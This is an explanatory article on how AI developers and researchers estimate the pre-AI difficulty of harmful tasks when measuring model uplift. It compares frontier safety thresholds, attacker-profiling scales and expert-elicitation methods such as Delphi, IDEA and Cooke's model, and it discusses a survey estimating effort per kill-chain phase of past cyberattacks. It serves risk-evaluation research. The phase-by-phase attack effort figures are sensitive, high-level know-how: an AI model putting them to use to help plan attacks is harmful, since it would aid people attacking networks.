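# Asking professionals how hard a harmful task was before AI: how reliable are the estimates?

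## What "the skill needed before AI" means, and why it has to be estimated

Companies that build large AI models, and the governments that oversee them, try to judge how much a model would help someone cause serious harm, such as by breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon. A model adds a great deal if it lets someone with an undergraduate degree do what used to take a specialist, but little if it only explains what a library explains just as well. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how hard the task was without the model, and for most harmful tasks nobody has measured that. Developers and researchers therefore often ask practitioners to estimate this. Practitioners are people whose lawful jobs use the skills a harmful task would need, such as virologists, or penetration testers, whom organisations pay to break into their own systems.

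The *pre-AI baseline* is the skill, time or money that a task required of a stated kind of person without useful AI help, or that person's chance of success. *Uplift* is the change from that baseline in what a person can achieve with AI. The *skill barrier* is the part of the difficulty that comes from what a person must know or be able to do, rather than from money, materials or access. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, issued in May 2026 to meet Californian and European law, notes that a nuclear weapon requires fissile material and specialised equipment as well as extensive, classified expertise. An AI model could therefore lower the skill barrier without bringing an attacker any closer to a weapon.

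### Uplift as a ratio

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose expressing uplift as a ratio: the performance of a person with AI divided by that of a person alone. A value of 1 means the AI made no difference, and 5 means it multiplied performance by five. If the measure is hours, fewer is better, so the ratio is the hours without AI divided by the hours with it.

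If a task takes a person 25 hours with AI and would really take 100 hours without it, the uplift is 100/25, so AI makes the task four times faster. But if nobody timed the unaided version, an expert has to estimate it. With an estimate of 200 hours, the same AI would appear to make the task eight times faster, and with an estimate of 50 hours, only twice as fast. The uplift is wrong by the same factor as the expert's estimate.

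Such an error can move a result past the threshold for concern. Vaccaro and colleagues advise researchers to plan studies around the smallest uplift that would worry them, and give fivefold as an example. The true uplift here is fourfold, which is below that threshold, but the 200-hour estimate makes it eightfold. Measuring hours saved instead of a ratio doesn't help. The true saving is 75 hours, while the two experts' estimates imply 175 and 25, so a fourfold disagreement about the baseline becomes a sevenfold disagreement about the benefit.

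Small probabilities make the problem worse. Suppose a beginner with AI has a 10% chance of completing some task. If the chance without AI was 1%, the uplift is tenfold; if it was 0.1%, the uplift is a hundredfold. It is hard to see what professional experience would teach anyone to tell those two baselines apart. If the chance without AI was zero, the fraction has no finite value. Vaccaro and colleagues read that case as a sign that AI has made an incapable person capable, and say it deserves the closest scrutiny. An expert who rounds a very small chance down to zero therefore puts the task in that category by mistake.

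The same paper describes the ratio's lack of a unit as an advantage because it lets researchers compare results across quite different tasks. Such comparisons are valid only if the studies set their baselines in the same way, and baselines can differ in at least four ways.

### Four choices that fix a baseline

Anyone answering "How hard was this before AI?" must first specify whose effort they mean, which resource they are counting, which tools the person could use, and what date counts as "before". Developers' published risk thresholds, the capability levels at which a company commits to extra safeguards, are the natural place to look for these choices because they usually refer to uplift. Most thresholds specify only some of the four.

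How hard a task is depends on who is doing it. A task that takes the median professional a week may take a novice a year, or be beyond the novice altogether, while an organised group that divides the work may finish it in two days. The term "novice" also has no standard definition. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies it to "anyone with a basic relevant technical background". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) refers to people with "basic technical backgrounds" and gives an undergraduate STEM degree as an example. A physics graduate clearly meets Anthropic's description, but whether they meet OpenAI's for a biological task depends on how "relevant" is interpreted.

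Other companies set different thresholds. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, collected every description of an attacker in twelve developers' safety policies as of April 2026. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, Amazon's policy describes "a non-subject matter expert", and the policy of G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, describes an individual "with only introductory biology experience". Cohere, Naver and Nvidia don't describe an attacker for CBRN threats or cyberattacks.

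Hours, money, training and chance of success can partly substitute for one another, since a group with money can hire the skill it lacks. A baseline that measures one of them therefore means little unless the others are held fixed. The policy of Magic, a developer of coding models, comes closer to doing this than most. As quoted by Zhang, it describes an attacker with the skill of a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing and has "a substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure. This fixes skill, time and money and leaves the chance of success to vary, but gives no number for "substantial". Even hours are ambiguous, because a hundred hours of work takes two and a half weeks for someone employed full time and several months for someone with only free evenings.

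Hardly anybody works without tools, so a fair baseline includes search engines, textbooks and existing software. Vaccaro and colleagues want people working without AI to have all the usual resources, because otherwise they would perform artificially badly and the AI would look more useful than it is. Existing software matters most in computing, where someone may be able to download in a minute a program that would take three weeks to write. In OpenAI's 2026 document, the lowest CBRN tier covers models with "minimal advantage compared to publicly available information or search engines". The document doesn't specify a date for the search engines, and today's show AI-written answers above their results, so on a literal reading the baseline includes some AI.

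**Which date.** OpenAI's next tier does give a date. Its test is whether the model offers a novice meaningful help "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021", wording unchanged from the company's April 2025 framework. Under a more general test in that framework, OpenAI tracks a type of harm only if it is "net new", meaning that it could not be caused at that scale, by that actor or for that cost with existing tools, again with 2021 as the example. That criterion includes all four choices, although each threat model still has to supply the values. For AI that speeds up AI research, however, the framework's baseline is how OpenAI's own researchers worked in 2024.

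Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The one for known weapons is whether a model can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, and it gives no date. The one for novel weapons concerns a team with, for example, millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs. It is whether a model lets that team do what would otherwise require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists, perhaps some hundreds worldwide. According to a footnote, "otherwise" could mean, for example, a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023. That baseline is not strictly pre-AI, because it includes those models. An expert who answers for 2021 and one who answers for 2023 could both be right and still give estimates that differ by however much the 2023 models helped. Anthropic (2026) revised this threshold in May 2026 to track its threat model better,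 so an expert's estimate for the earlier wording may not fit the current one.

According to a commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has two CBRN levels, both about capabilities that could let "low- to medium-resourced actors" pose a material risk. The lower level concerns "significant" harm and the higher one "severe" harm. Describing attackers by their resources puts a virologist with little money in the same class as a layperson with little money, though the layperson faces a much higher skill barrier.

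The OpenAI and Anthropic thresholds compare as follows.

| Threshold | Whose effort | What changes | Tools in the baseline | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, CBRN Tier 1 | mostly open; experts for minor uplift | size of the advantage | public information or search engines | none |
| OpenAI, CBRN Tier 2 | novice with a basic relevant technical background | ability to create a known biological or chemical threat | unlimited access to the tools of the time | 2021 |
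| OpenAI, cyber Tier 2 | small organisations | bottlenecks to scaling operations | none named | none |
| OpenAI, AI self-improvement (High) | OpenAI's researchers | the equivalent of a mid-career engineer as assistant | none named | 2024 |
| Anthropic, known weapons | people with basic technical backgrounds | ability to make or obtain, and deploy | none named | none |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | well-resourced team | need for a world-leading specialist | best AI models of the time | 2023 |

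A practitioner who estimates the baseline for one row has said very little about the others. The wording may also change again. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced in August that the company would revise its Preparedness Framework, though for reasons of monitoring, alignment and security, not baselines.

### Scales for describing an attacker

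Of the four choices, the first has received the most systematic work. In 2024 the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, published a five-step scale of "operational capacity" in a study of how to protect model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained AI model, from theft. In Zhang's summary the steps are:

- OC1: amateur attempts
- OC2: professional opportunistic efforts
- OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats
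- OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions
- OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions

RAND describes each step by the number of people, their knowledge, their infrastructure, their money and their time. At OC2, for instance, a single person proficient in information security has a few weeks, up to $10,000 and personal equipment. This is a far more useful baseline than "moderately skilled", because an expert can picture that person and estimate what they would get done in those weeks. But each step combines all five measures, so the scale has no obvious place for a brilliant amateur with no money. RAND also made the scale for one kind of crime, the theft of AI model weights, so a person can rank low on it and still know a good deal of biology. Google DeepMind's previous framework, which Zhang quotes, used the scale for its original purpose,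 stating that the people whom AI would help most with CBRN weapons were unlikely to threaten a theft of weights at the level of an OC3 group.

Zhang's own proposal takes the bundle apart into six attributes, each with four or five tiers. One of them, technical sophistication, concerns how well an attacker can run and modify AI models. It affects what the attacker achieves with AI and has no bearing on the pre-AI baseline. The other five do:

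- prior domain knowledge, from "uninformed" to "authoritative"
- organisational capacity, from a lone actor or small cluster to an institution with a hundred or more members
- operational infrastructure, from publicly available resources to large facilities
- financial capacity, from under $1,000 to over $10 million
- time horizon, from under a day to over six months

Together these five allow 2,500 profiles, and calling someone a "novice" specifies only one of the five. The skill barrier is mainly prior domain knowledge. Zhang's tiers for it draw on research about tacit knowledge, which people gain by practice and find hard to put in writing.

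Zhang's argument for such a scheme is that developers who assume different attackers are each "measuring a delta against a different zero". Ratings of companies' environmental and social record have a similar problem, Zhang says. The scores of six agencies correlated at only 0.38 to 0.71, partly because the agencies had chosen different attributes to rate. Organisations may have good reasons to worry about different attackers, and Zhang says the scheme would not stop them, because they would only have to write their assumption down where others can see it. That seems right, but while a full profile makes the question put to an expert precise, it doesn't ensure that the expert knows the answer.

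### Why direct measurements are rare

The simplest way to find a baseline would be to watch and time people of the stated kind as they attempt the task. For most of these tasks, that would be a crime or would endanger the participants and people nearby. Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that researchers must use proxies, which are safe tasks that resemble the dangerous one, and warn that performance on a proxy does not always predict performance on the real task. As a minimum standard, they suggest that results on a proxy should predict results on similar tasks with an out-of-sample R² above, for example, 0.25. A proxy that just meets this standard leaves about three quarters of the variation unexplained even among safe tasks, before researchers extend the result to a harmful one.

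History provides limited evidence of how much skill these tasks required. Few attacks with biological weapons have succeeded, and those who carried out the most capable cyber operations have strong reasons to keep their methods and costs secret. Failures mostly leave no record, which biases the record that remains. For example, if ten groups attempt the same task, one might succeed after 100 hours while the other nine give up after 300 hours each. An investigator who later studies only the success would find that the task took 100 hours. But the ten groups together spent 2,800 hours to produce one success, and a newcomer's chance of matching it was one in ten.

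Developers face the same gap when they assess their own models. In its *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* of November 2025, Google DeepMind described its estimates of harm from CBRN scenarios as "highly uncertain given the lack of historical and empirical data". It based them on published literature, case studies, expert surveys and the judgement of its own staff. Vaccaro and colleagues found that reports of red-teaming, in which testers try to draw harmful output from a model, rarely include a baseline measure of what a motivated person could do with ordinary tools. They also found small samples and missing comparison groups in uplift studies published by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

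So the figure usually comes from judgement, and the case for trusting it rests on several kinds of evidence. Many of the estimates come from structured elicitation, a fixed procedure for collecting, discussing and combining expert judgements as numbers with stated uncertainty. Surveys of security professionals ask how much effort went into past cyberattacks. For biological weapons, researchers have surveyed experts and studied past programmes to learn which barriers held people back. Comparing separate panels that faced similar questions shows how far the answer depends on who was asked. Measured completion times for harmless tasks provide a check on professionals' time estimates. Psychologists have run experiments on how well experts judge what beginners can do and on hindsight bias, the tendency to judge a problem easier once one knows the solution. In some red-team exercises, people play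 the attacker and experts assess their plans or actions. Uplift trials randomly assign people to work with or without AI. The group without it, the control arm, comes closest to a direct measurement of the baseline, although people who still work without AI are becoming hard to find.

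## How structured elicitation turns judgements into numbers

A penetration tester who is asked how long a job would have taken a beginner in 2021 may answer "a couple of weeks". That could mean five days or a month, and it doesn't show how sure the tester is. Structured elicitation replaces such answers with numbers and ranges. Researchers mostly use one of four procedures: Delphi, IDEA, the Sheffield framework or Cooke's classical model. They differ mainly in how much the experts talk to one another and whether anyone tests the experts before relying on their answers.

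### Rounds, ranges and averages

RAND researchers devised the Delphi method in the 1950s. Each expert answers a questionnaire privately and gives reasons. The organisers circulate the group's answers and reasons without names, and the experts answer again. This repeats for a set number of rounds or until the answers stop changing. Because the experts don't know who said what, a senior person can't sway the others by rank. But people may move towards the middle of the group's answers simply because they have seen them, so close agreement in the last round is weak evidence that the group is right.

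IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) is a modified Delphi method described in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018). The experts first clarify what the question means and give private estimates. They then see everyone's estimates side by side and discuss them with a facilitator, who helps them find out whether they read the question differently or know of different evidence. Each expert then makes a second private estimate. The organisers combine the second estimates with a formula, so the experts don't need to reach a consensus.

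For each quantity, IDEA has four questions, in this order:

1. What is the lowest the value could realistically be?
2. What is the highest?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between your lowest and highest?

Earlier experiments had found that this format reduces overconfidence. Experts give their ranges at different confidence levels, so the organisers rescale the ranges before comparing them. Suppose an expert says 20 to 100 hours, with a best guess of 40, and is 60% confident in that range. The simplest way to get an 80% range is to multiply the distance from the best guess to each end by 80/60, which gives about 13 to 120 hours. This method can produce impossible values. If the same expert had given a lowest value of 10 hours and been 50% confident, the rescaled range would start at minus 8 hours.

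Statisticians at the University of Sheffield developed the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, or SHELF, which combines experts' judgements by group agreement instead of using a formula. The experts write down their own judgements, a facilitator fits a probability distribution to each, and the group discusses the differences. They then agree on the distribution that a rational, impartial observer would hold after listening to the discussion. One person's good argument can influence the result more than it would in an average, but so can a forceful personality, and someone reading the final distribution can't easily tell which of the two shaped it.

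When the organisers do average, the result depends on whether they average the end points of the experts' ranges or their full probability distributions. Suppose one expert is 90% sure that a task takes 10 to 20 hours, and another is 90% sure that it takes 100 to 200. Averaging the end points gives 55 to 110 hours, which excludes everything the first expert thought likely and most of what the second did. Averaging the distributions gives a range of roughly 10 to 200 hours, which fairly reflects what the pair knows. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, report that end-point averages were significantly miscalibrated in 18 of 33 expert panels, and that practitioners often use them anyway because they are easier to compute.

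### Cooke's calibration score

None of these procedures requires a check on whether the experts are good at estimating. Roger Cooke, then at Delft University of Technology, built such a check into the classical model, which dates from the late 1980s. The experts answer seed questions from their own field alongside the target questions, and the organisers know the answers to the seed questions or soon will. The experts should be able to give ranges that contain these answers about as often as they say, even if they don't know the exact answers.

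For every question, an expert states three values: a 5% point, which the expert thinks the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a 50% point and a 95% point. These divide the scale into four ranges. Over many questions, a well-calibrated expert should find 5% of the true answers in the lowest range, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest. Write *p* for these expected shares, *s* for the shares observed and *N* for the number of seed questions. The test statistic is

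2*N* · Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*)

with the sum running over the four ranges. It is zero when the observed shares match the expected ones exactly, and it grows as they diverge. The analyst compares it with a chi-square distribution with 3 degrees of freedom (three, because once three shares are known the fourth follows). The resulting p-value is the calibration score. It is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by bad luck, do at least this poorly, so a score near 1 is good and a score near 0 is bad.

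Take an expert who answers 20 seed questions and finds five true answers in each range.

| Range | Expected share *p* | Observed share *s* | *s* ln(*s*/*p*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| below the 5% point | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.402 |
| 5% to 50% point | 0.45 | 0.25 | −0.147 |
| 50% to 95% point | 0.45 | 0.25 | −0.147 |
| above the 95% point | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.402 |

The last column adds up to 0.511. Multiplying by 2*N* = 40 gives about 20.4, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.00014. The expert claimed to be 90% sure each time, so about two of the 20 answers should have fallen outside the ranges. Ten did, so the expert is badly overconfident.

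An expert can also score low by consistently guessing too low. Suppose all 20 answers fall between the expert's 50% and 95% points, so every range contains the truth but every best estimate is too low. The statistic is then about 31.9 and the score is below one in a million, worse than the overconfident expert's. This is useful for pre-AI baselines, since a practitioner who always underestimates how long things take would fail the test even with generous ranges.

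The score distinguishes poorly between experts when there are few questions. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, describe two experts who answer ten seed questions with identical 5% and 95% points. The first gets 0.83, the highest score possible with ten questions. The second differs only in four medians, which exactly match the true values, but gets 0.39 because an exact match counts as falling in the range below the median. The chi-square distribution is also a poor approximation with ten questions. Hanea and Nane therefore advise against giving much weight to differences between respectable scores, and treat 0.05 as a rough pass mark.

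Of 322 experts in studies done before 2006, 73% failed this test, scoring below 0.05. Organisations had brought in all these experts to advise on real decisions, and the questions came from their own fields.

### Information and weights

An expert could pass the calibration test with ranges so wide that they are useless. The classical model therefore adds an information score, which measures how far an expert's answer departs from spreading the probability evenly over all plausible values. To set the range of plausible values, the analyst takes the span that covers every expert's values and, on seed questions, the true answer, and usually adds 10% at each end. The information score for one question is Σ *p* ln(*p*/*r*), summed over the expert's four ranges, where *p* is the probability assigned to a range and *r* is the share of the span it covers. The analyst then averages the score over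 the questions.

On a percentage question, an expert who gives 5, 15 and 25 as the three points scores about 1.2, and one who gives 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55. The score measures how concentrated the probability is, so a wide range can score as well as a narrow one. Hanea and Nane show that 15, 17 and 75 scores about the same as 40, 50 and 60, because the first expert has put 45% of the probability between 15 and 17. The score also depends on the rest of the panel, because one colleague's extreme upper limit lengthens the span and can make everyone else look better informed.

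An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score multiplied by their information score, and it drops to zero if calibration is below a cutoff. Differences in weight come mostly from calibration, because calibration scores in one panel can differ by several powers of ten while information scores rarely differ by more than a factor of ten. An expert with a calibration score of 0.40 and an information score of 1 has a combined score of 0.40. The overconfident expert from the table would have a combined score of about 0.0004 even with an information score of 3, and so would get about a thousandth of the first expert's weight.

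The analyst tries each possible cutoff and keeps the one whose weighted combination scores best on the seed questions. This can remove nearly everyone, and in 12 of the 33 panels that Colson and Cooke studied, the best-scoring combination used only one expert. Hanea and Nane respond that the other experts still help to set the span, and that their knowledge is often already reflected in someone else's answer. Even so, readers told that a panel had ten members may not realise that the final number came from one of them.

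Very small probabilities, which matter a great deal for novices attempting hard tasks, pose a further difficulty. Experts often write 0% when asked for the 5% point of a tiny percentage. The mathematics doesn't allow zero, so analysts usually raise the figure by something like 10⁻⁸, as Hanea and Nane explain. This is harmless in most studies. But when uplift is expressed as a ratio, the baseline is the denominator, and dividing by the low end of such a range would produce an uplift in the millions that reflects only the adjustment.

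### How the weights do on new questions

Researchers test the model with cross-validation because the answers to the target questions seldom become known. They set some seed questions aside, calculate the experts' weights from the rest, and see how well the weighted combination predicts the answers to the ones set aside. They usually compare its performance with that of an equal-weight average of the experts' distributions.

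Colson and Cooke did this for 33 panels that organisations had commissioned between 2006 and March 2015, with 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seed questions each. When they tested the weights on the same questions that had produced them, performance weights beat equal weights in all but one panel, and their combined score was on average 3.4 times as high. When they calculated the weights from 80% of the questions and tested them on the other 20%, performance weights still did better in 26 of 33 panels, but their combined score was on average only 1.4 times as high. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least as lopsided as 26 of 33 would occur about once in a thousand tries.

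The shrinkage came from calibration. On new questions, the performance-weighted combination had only about three quarters of the plain average's calibration score, but it scored better overall because it was twice as informative. Whether that is a good trade depends on how the estimate will be used. For a pre-AI baseline, there is a case for the plain average, with its wider and better-calibrated ranges, because a falsely narrow estimate can push an uplift figure over a threshold.

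The size of the advantage has been in dispute since 2008, when the decision analyst Robert Clemen first examined how well the model did on questions that hadn't been used to set its weights. According to Colson and Cooke, Clemen removed one seed question at a time in 14 studies and found that performance weights did better in nine, which could easily be chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng extended the analysis to 28 studies and found a significant advantage, then extended it to 40 and found no significant advantage.

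Cooke replies that removing one question at a time biases the test against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%, and the coin lands heads and tails equally often. Both experts get equal weight, and their combined forecast is 50%, which is correct. If one tail is removed, the remaining tosses contain an extra head, so the first expert gets four times the second's weight and the combined forecast rises to 68% heads. That forecast is then scored on the missing toss, which was a tail. Removing a head causes the same error in reverse. The arithmetic is right, and it does show that the early tests understated the model's performance, but not by how much in real panels.

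Larger tests have favoured Cooke's method. Justin Eggstaff and colleagues tried every possible way of dividing the seed questions in 62 studies and found that performance weights had a significant advantage, with the closer median in 74% of 75 million predictions. Those predictions reuse the same few questions, so they are much weaker evidence than their number suggests. Colson and Cooke combined 40 of these studies with 33 of their own and found that performance weights did better in 54 of the 73.

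Some doubts remain about performance weights. About half of the 33 panels had ten seed questions, so setting the weights on 80% of them leaves only two for testing. Colson and Cooke respond that this weakens the test equally for both methods. Different teams' programs have also given different results for the same studies, and Eggstaff's is the only cross-validation program that fully agrees with Cooke's software, after corrections. Cooke also invented the model and co-wrote its main validation. In one panel, performance weights did worse than equal weights however the questions were divided. The best single expert's calibration predicted where performance weights would help, with a rank correlation of 0.50, but the number of experts and the number of seed questions did not. The model therefore works by finding good estimators and helps little when a panel has none.

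### Groups, individuals and reputations

The evidence for IDEA is more about combining estimates from a group than about how to weight them. Hemming and colleagues recruited 76 people with varying knowledge of the Great Barrier Reef and randomly assigned them to eight groups. They all estimated the same 14 quantities that monitoring programmes would soon measure, such as turtle strandings and the number of days with water above 28°C. The groups' combined estimates were almost always better than those of individuals when compared with the measurements, and second-round estimates were better than first-round ones.

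The first result is partly arithmetic. The error of a group's average is never greater than the members' average error, and it is smaller whenever some members guess too high and others too low. If everyone errs in the same direction, averaging doesn't reduce the error. Three practitioners who say 50, 80 and 110 hours for a task that takes 200 have an average error of 120 hours, and the error of their average is also 120 hours. This matters for baselines because the curse of knowledge, the difficulty experts have in imagining a beginner's view, could bias a whole panel in the same direction. The gain from discussion is more interesting because Hemming and colleagues attribute it partly to clearing up ambiguous wording, and questions about "novices" and "before AI" contain a lot of ambiguous wording.

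Organisers who can't test their experts usually pick them by reputation. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) examined how well that works in *Expert Status and Performance*, a study of 123 experts at six workshops in Australia and New Zealand on subjects from frog ecology to public health. After short introductions, participants rated from 0 to 10 how well they and each of the others would answer questions on the workshop's topic. They then answered five to ten factual questions, discussed the group's answers and answered again.

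Participants agreed closely about who the experts were. Self-ratings and colleagues' ratings correlated at 0.68 to 0.94, even in workshops where most people had just met. But the ratings were poor predictors of accuracy. After discussion, the correlation between a person's rating and the size of their errors ranged from −0.47 to 0.12 across the workshops (negative means that better-regarded people were more accurate), and none was statistically significant. Discussion improved average accuracy in every workshop. With one slight exception, the group's average after discussion was about as accurate as the most highly regarded person had been beforehand, or more accurate.

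Status may still be weakly related to accuracy. Each workshop had only 13 to 25 people, too few to detect a modest relationship, and five of the six correlations after discussion were negative. Weighted by group size, they average about −0.18, which would mean that status accounts for about 3% of the differences in accuracy. This suggests that choosing the most eminent virologist over a competent one improves accuracy very little. It doesn't suggest that laypeople would have done as well, because almost everyone in the workshops had some relevant training.

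Narrow specialisation may not help much either. *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* compared forecasts from researchers with expertise in the particular study and researchers with only general expertise. The specialists were more optimistic and had a slightly higher average error score (0.61 against 0.52), though the difference could be due to chance.

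### Seed questions close to the target

Performance weighting has so far succeeded only on seed questions. That success carries over to a target question only if the people who do well on the seed questions also do well on the target, which Hanea and Nane describe as one of the model's main assumptions. Hanea and Nane rank kinds of seed question by how close they are to the target, and each kind would need something different for a harmful task.

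| Seed question | Hanea and Nane's rating | What it would need for a harmful task |
|---|---|---|
| Same subject, answer still to come | most desirable | someone to measure the task soon afterwards |
| Same subject, answer already exists | reasonably desirable | records of past attempts that the experts haven't seen |
| Adjacent subject, answer still to come | reasonably desirable | new measurements of a similar harmless task |
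| Adjacent subject, answer already exists | last resort | existing measurements of a similar harmless task |

Seed questions on the same subject are hardly ever available, for the same reasons that direct measurements are rare. The alternative is to use questions on adjacent subjects, but there is little evidence on how well this works. Hanea and Nane write that nobody yet knows how well experts can extend their knowledge to neighbouring fields, and they see no reason to assume that skill at one kind of question transfers to another. They cite a couple of studies in which experts who were better at estimating single quantities were worse at estimating how those quantities depended on each other.

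Seed questions are normally about facts in the expert's field, such as how many infections a province had, but a baseline question such as "How long would this take a beginner?" is about someone else's abilities. A virologist could therefore be very well calibrated on virology and still misjudge the beginner.

Usable answers are also becoming scarcer. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) note that an insurer can check a flood model against flood records, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe haven't happened. They expect true figures for attacks carried out without AI to become harder to obtain as attackers build AI into their work in ways outsiders can't see.

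In practice, researchers tend to keep the structured procedure but drop the scoring of experts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation SaferAI, applied IDEA to cyberattacks. The team gave the experts simple calibration exercises, then weighted their estimates equally. It used the full procedure to estimate uplift, but drew up the baseline figures itself from incident data and case histories and had at least one specialist review each scenario. An error in the baseline can also affect the uplift results, because the team didn't estimate uplift for steps whose baseline chance of success was above 85%.

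To test whether such a review would catch mistakes, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, along with the reasons given for them. The reviewer objected to all three. This suggests that the review can catch careless mistakes, but the test involved one person and planted errors, and it can't reveal an error that the team and the reviewer share. Murray and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their other checks, since two methods that agree may both be wrong. They hope to register predictions before uplift trials and compare them with the results. That would provide real answers, but only for the safe tasks that such trials use, which belong in the adjacent rows of the table.

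## Surveys of security professionals about the effort behind past cyberattacks

One way to get a baseline from practitioners is to describe a real attack and ask how much work it would take to repeat it. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) asked this of ten offensive security experts at Google, who attack computer systems to find their weaknesses.

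Rodriguez and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, wanted the figures because they think the main danger from AI in this field is a sharp drop in the effort attacks require. Some stages of a sophisticated attack have needed so much time and expertise that only well-funded groups could manage them, and AI might make those stages easy. The researchers propose to track the effort needed for a basket of typical attacks as AI improves, much as statisticians measure inflation by tracking the price of a basket of goods. The survey was meant to show which stages took a lot of effort without AI.

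### How the Google DeepMind survey worked

Rodriguez and colleagues chose thirteen attacks from 2010 onwards that had done exceptional damage or could have. They include the Stuxnet sabotage program, the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, the WannaCry ransomware, the SolarWinds espionage campaign and the Equifax data breach. The researchers split each attack into the seven phases of the "cyber kill chain", a scheme from the defence company Lockheed Martin. The phases are reconnaissance, weaponization (preparing the malicious software), delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and "actions on objectives" (carrying out the attacker's goal).

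Each expert received two attacks, with a detailed description of what the attackers had done and achieved in every phase. For each phase, the expert estimated:

- the days of work and the direct expenses, such as hardware, both as ranges
- their own confidence in each estimate, as low, medium or high
- the least that a sophisticated attacker might need

The first item always referred to the same imaginary person, a security expert of median skill at Google, working without AI tools. Using the same person makes the thirteen attacks comparable even though very different groups carried them out. The survey asked about the minimum so that the original attackers' mistakes wouldn't count as part of the job.

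Ten experts each assessed two attacks. Seven of the thirteen attacks had two assessors, who read each other's estimates and reasons and could revise their own. The other six had one assessor, and a second expert commented anonymously on the assessment. This process resembles a Delphi study with a single exchange, but it involved only two experts per attack instead of a larger group, and the sole assessors had no second full set of estimates to compare with their own.

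The ranges follow an earlier method that Haga, Meland and Sindre developed for estimating the cost of attacks on new technology with little incident data (*Breaking the cyber kill chain by modelling resource costs*, 2020). For each phase of an attack, an analyst lists the resources the attacker needs and the alternative ways to get each one. Every alternative has a cost range and a confidence value from 0 to 1. The attack's minimum cost is the sum of the cheapest alternatives, and its maximum is the sum of the most expensive. The paper's example is an attack on a ship's electronic chart display. Its cost range is wide, mostly because the attacker could study either a real unit, which costs $10,000 to $30,000, or cheaper software.

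That range describes how many ways there are to do the job, and Haga and colleagues point out that a wide one doesn't necessarily mean the estimate is inaccurate. In the IDEA protocol, however, a wide range means the expert is unsure. Rodriguez and colleagues say they asked for ranges to make the estimates more general, which is closer to the first meaning, but an expert filling in a lowest and a highest number of days could easily be expressing uncertainty instead. Because the experts gave their confidence in words instead of percentages, nobody could score the ranges for calibration even if the true figures became known.

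Haga and colleagues didn't test their costs either. The figures in their ship example were their own best estimates. Eight security professionals tried the software and agreed that it would raise awareness of threats, though seven found it hard to tell a resource from a resource alternative. The overall confidence value is also hard to interpret, because the method multiplies the values for all the resources together. Fourteen resources at 0.9 each would give 0.23, even if the analyst was confident about every price. The value is mainly useful for comparing attacks.

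### The published averages

Rodriguez and colleagues multiplied the experts' estimates, in days, by a salary of $500,000 and published the average cost of each phase. They don't state what period the salary covers. If it is a year, the $206,700 for weaponization is about 0.41 person-years, or five months of one person's work. The last column of the table shows the same conversion for every phase, assuming 240 working days in a year.

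| Phase | *n* | Average share of resources | Average cost | Implied working days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 9 | 35.94% | $206,700 | 99 |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.20% | $44,800 | 22 |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.60% | $525,000 | 252 |
| Actions on objectives, without SolarWinds | not given | 11.00% | $16,500 | 8 |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.82% | $19,300 | 9 |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.30% | $15,800 | 8 |
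| Command and control | 3 | 6.40% | $17,300 | 8 |
| Installation | 2 | 3.20% | $8,300 | 4 |

The estimates in days are more useful as a baseline than the dollar figures, which depend on what Google pays. An attacker who earned $50,000 a year and worked at the same speed would spend about $20,700 worth of time on weaponization. The dollar figures may also omit the direct expenses that the experts estimated, since the conversion as described covers only the days of work.

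It is unclear which attacks the averages cover. The researchers call a phase a bottleneck if it needs at least 10% of an attack's total resources, and *n* seems to be the number of attacks in which the phase was a bottleneck. They describe the high figures for weaponization and reconnaissance as averages over those attacks only. But if all seven shares were calculated that way, none could be below 10%, and four are. The seven shares also add up to about 100.5%, roughly the total expected if each were an average over all thirteen attacks. The percentages therefore probably cover all thirteen, though the dollar averages could cover a different set.

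The difference matters most for SolarWinds, which raises the average cost of the last phase from $16,500 to $525,000, a factor of 32. If the averages cover all thirteen attacks, the experts must have estimated that this phase of SolarWinds cost about $6.6 million, or 13 person-years of work, and made up 97% of the attack's total cost. If the averages cover only the five attacks in which the phase was a bottleneck, the figures are about $2.6 million, five person-years and 44%. Either way, the $525,000 average depends almost entirely on one or two people's estimates for one attack.

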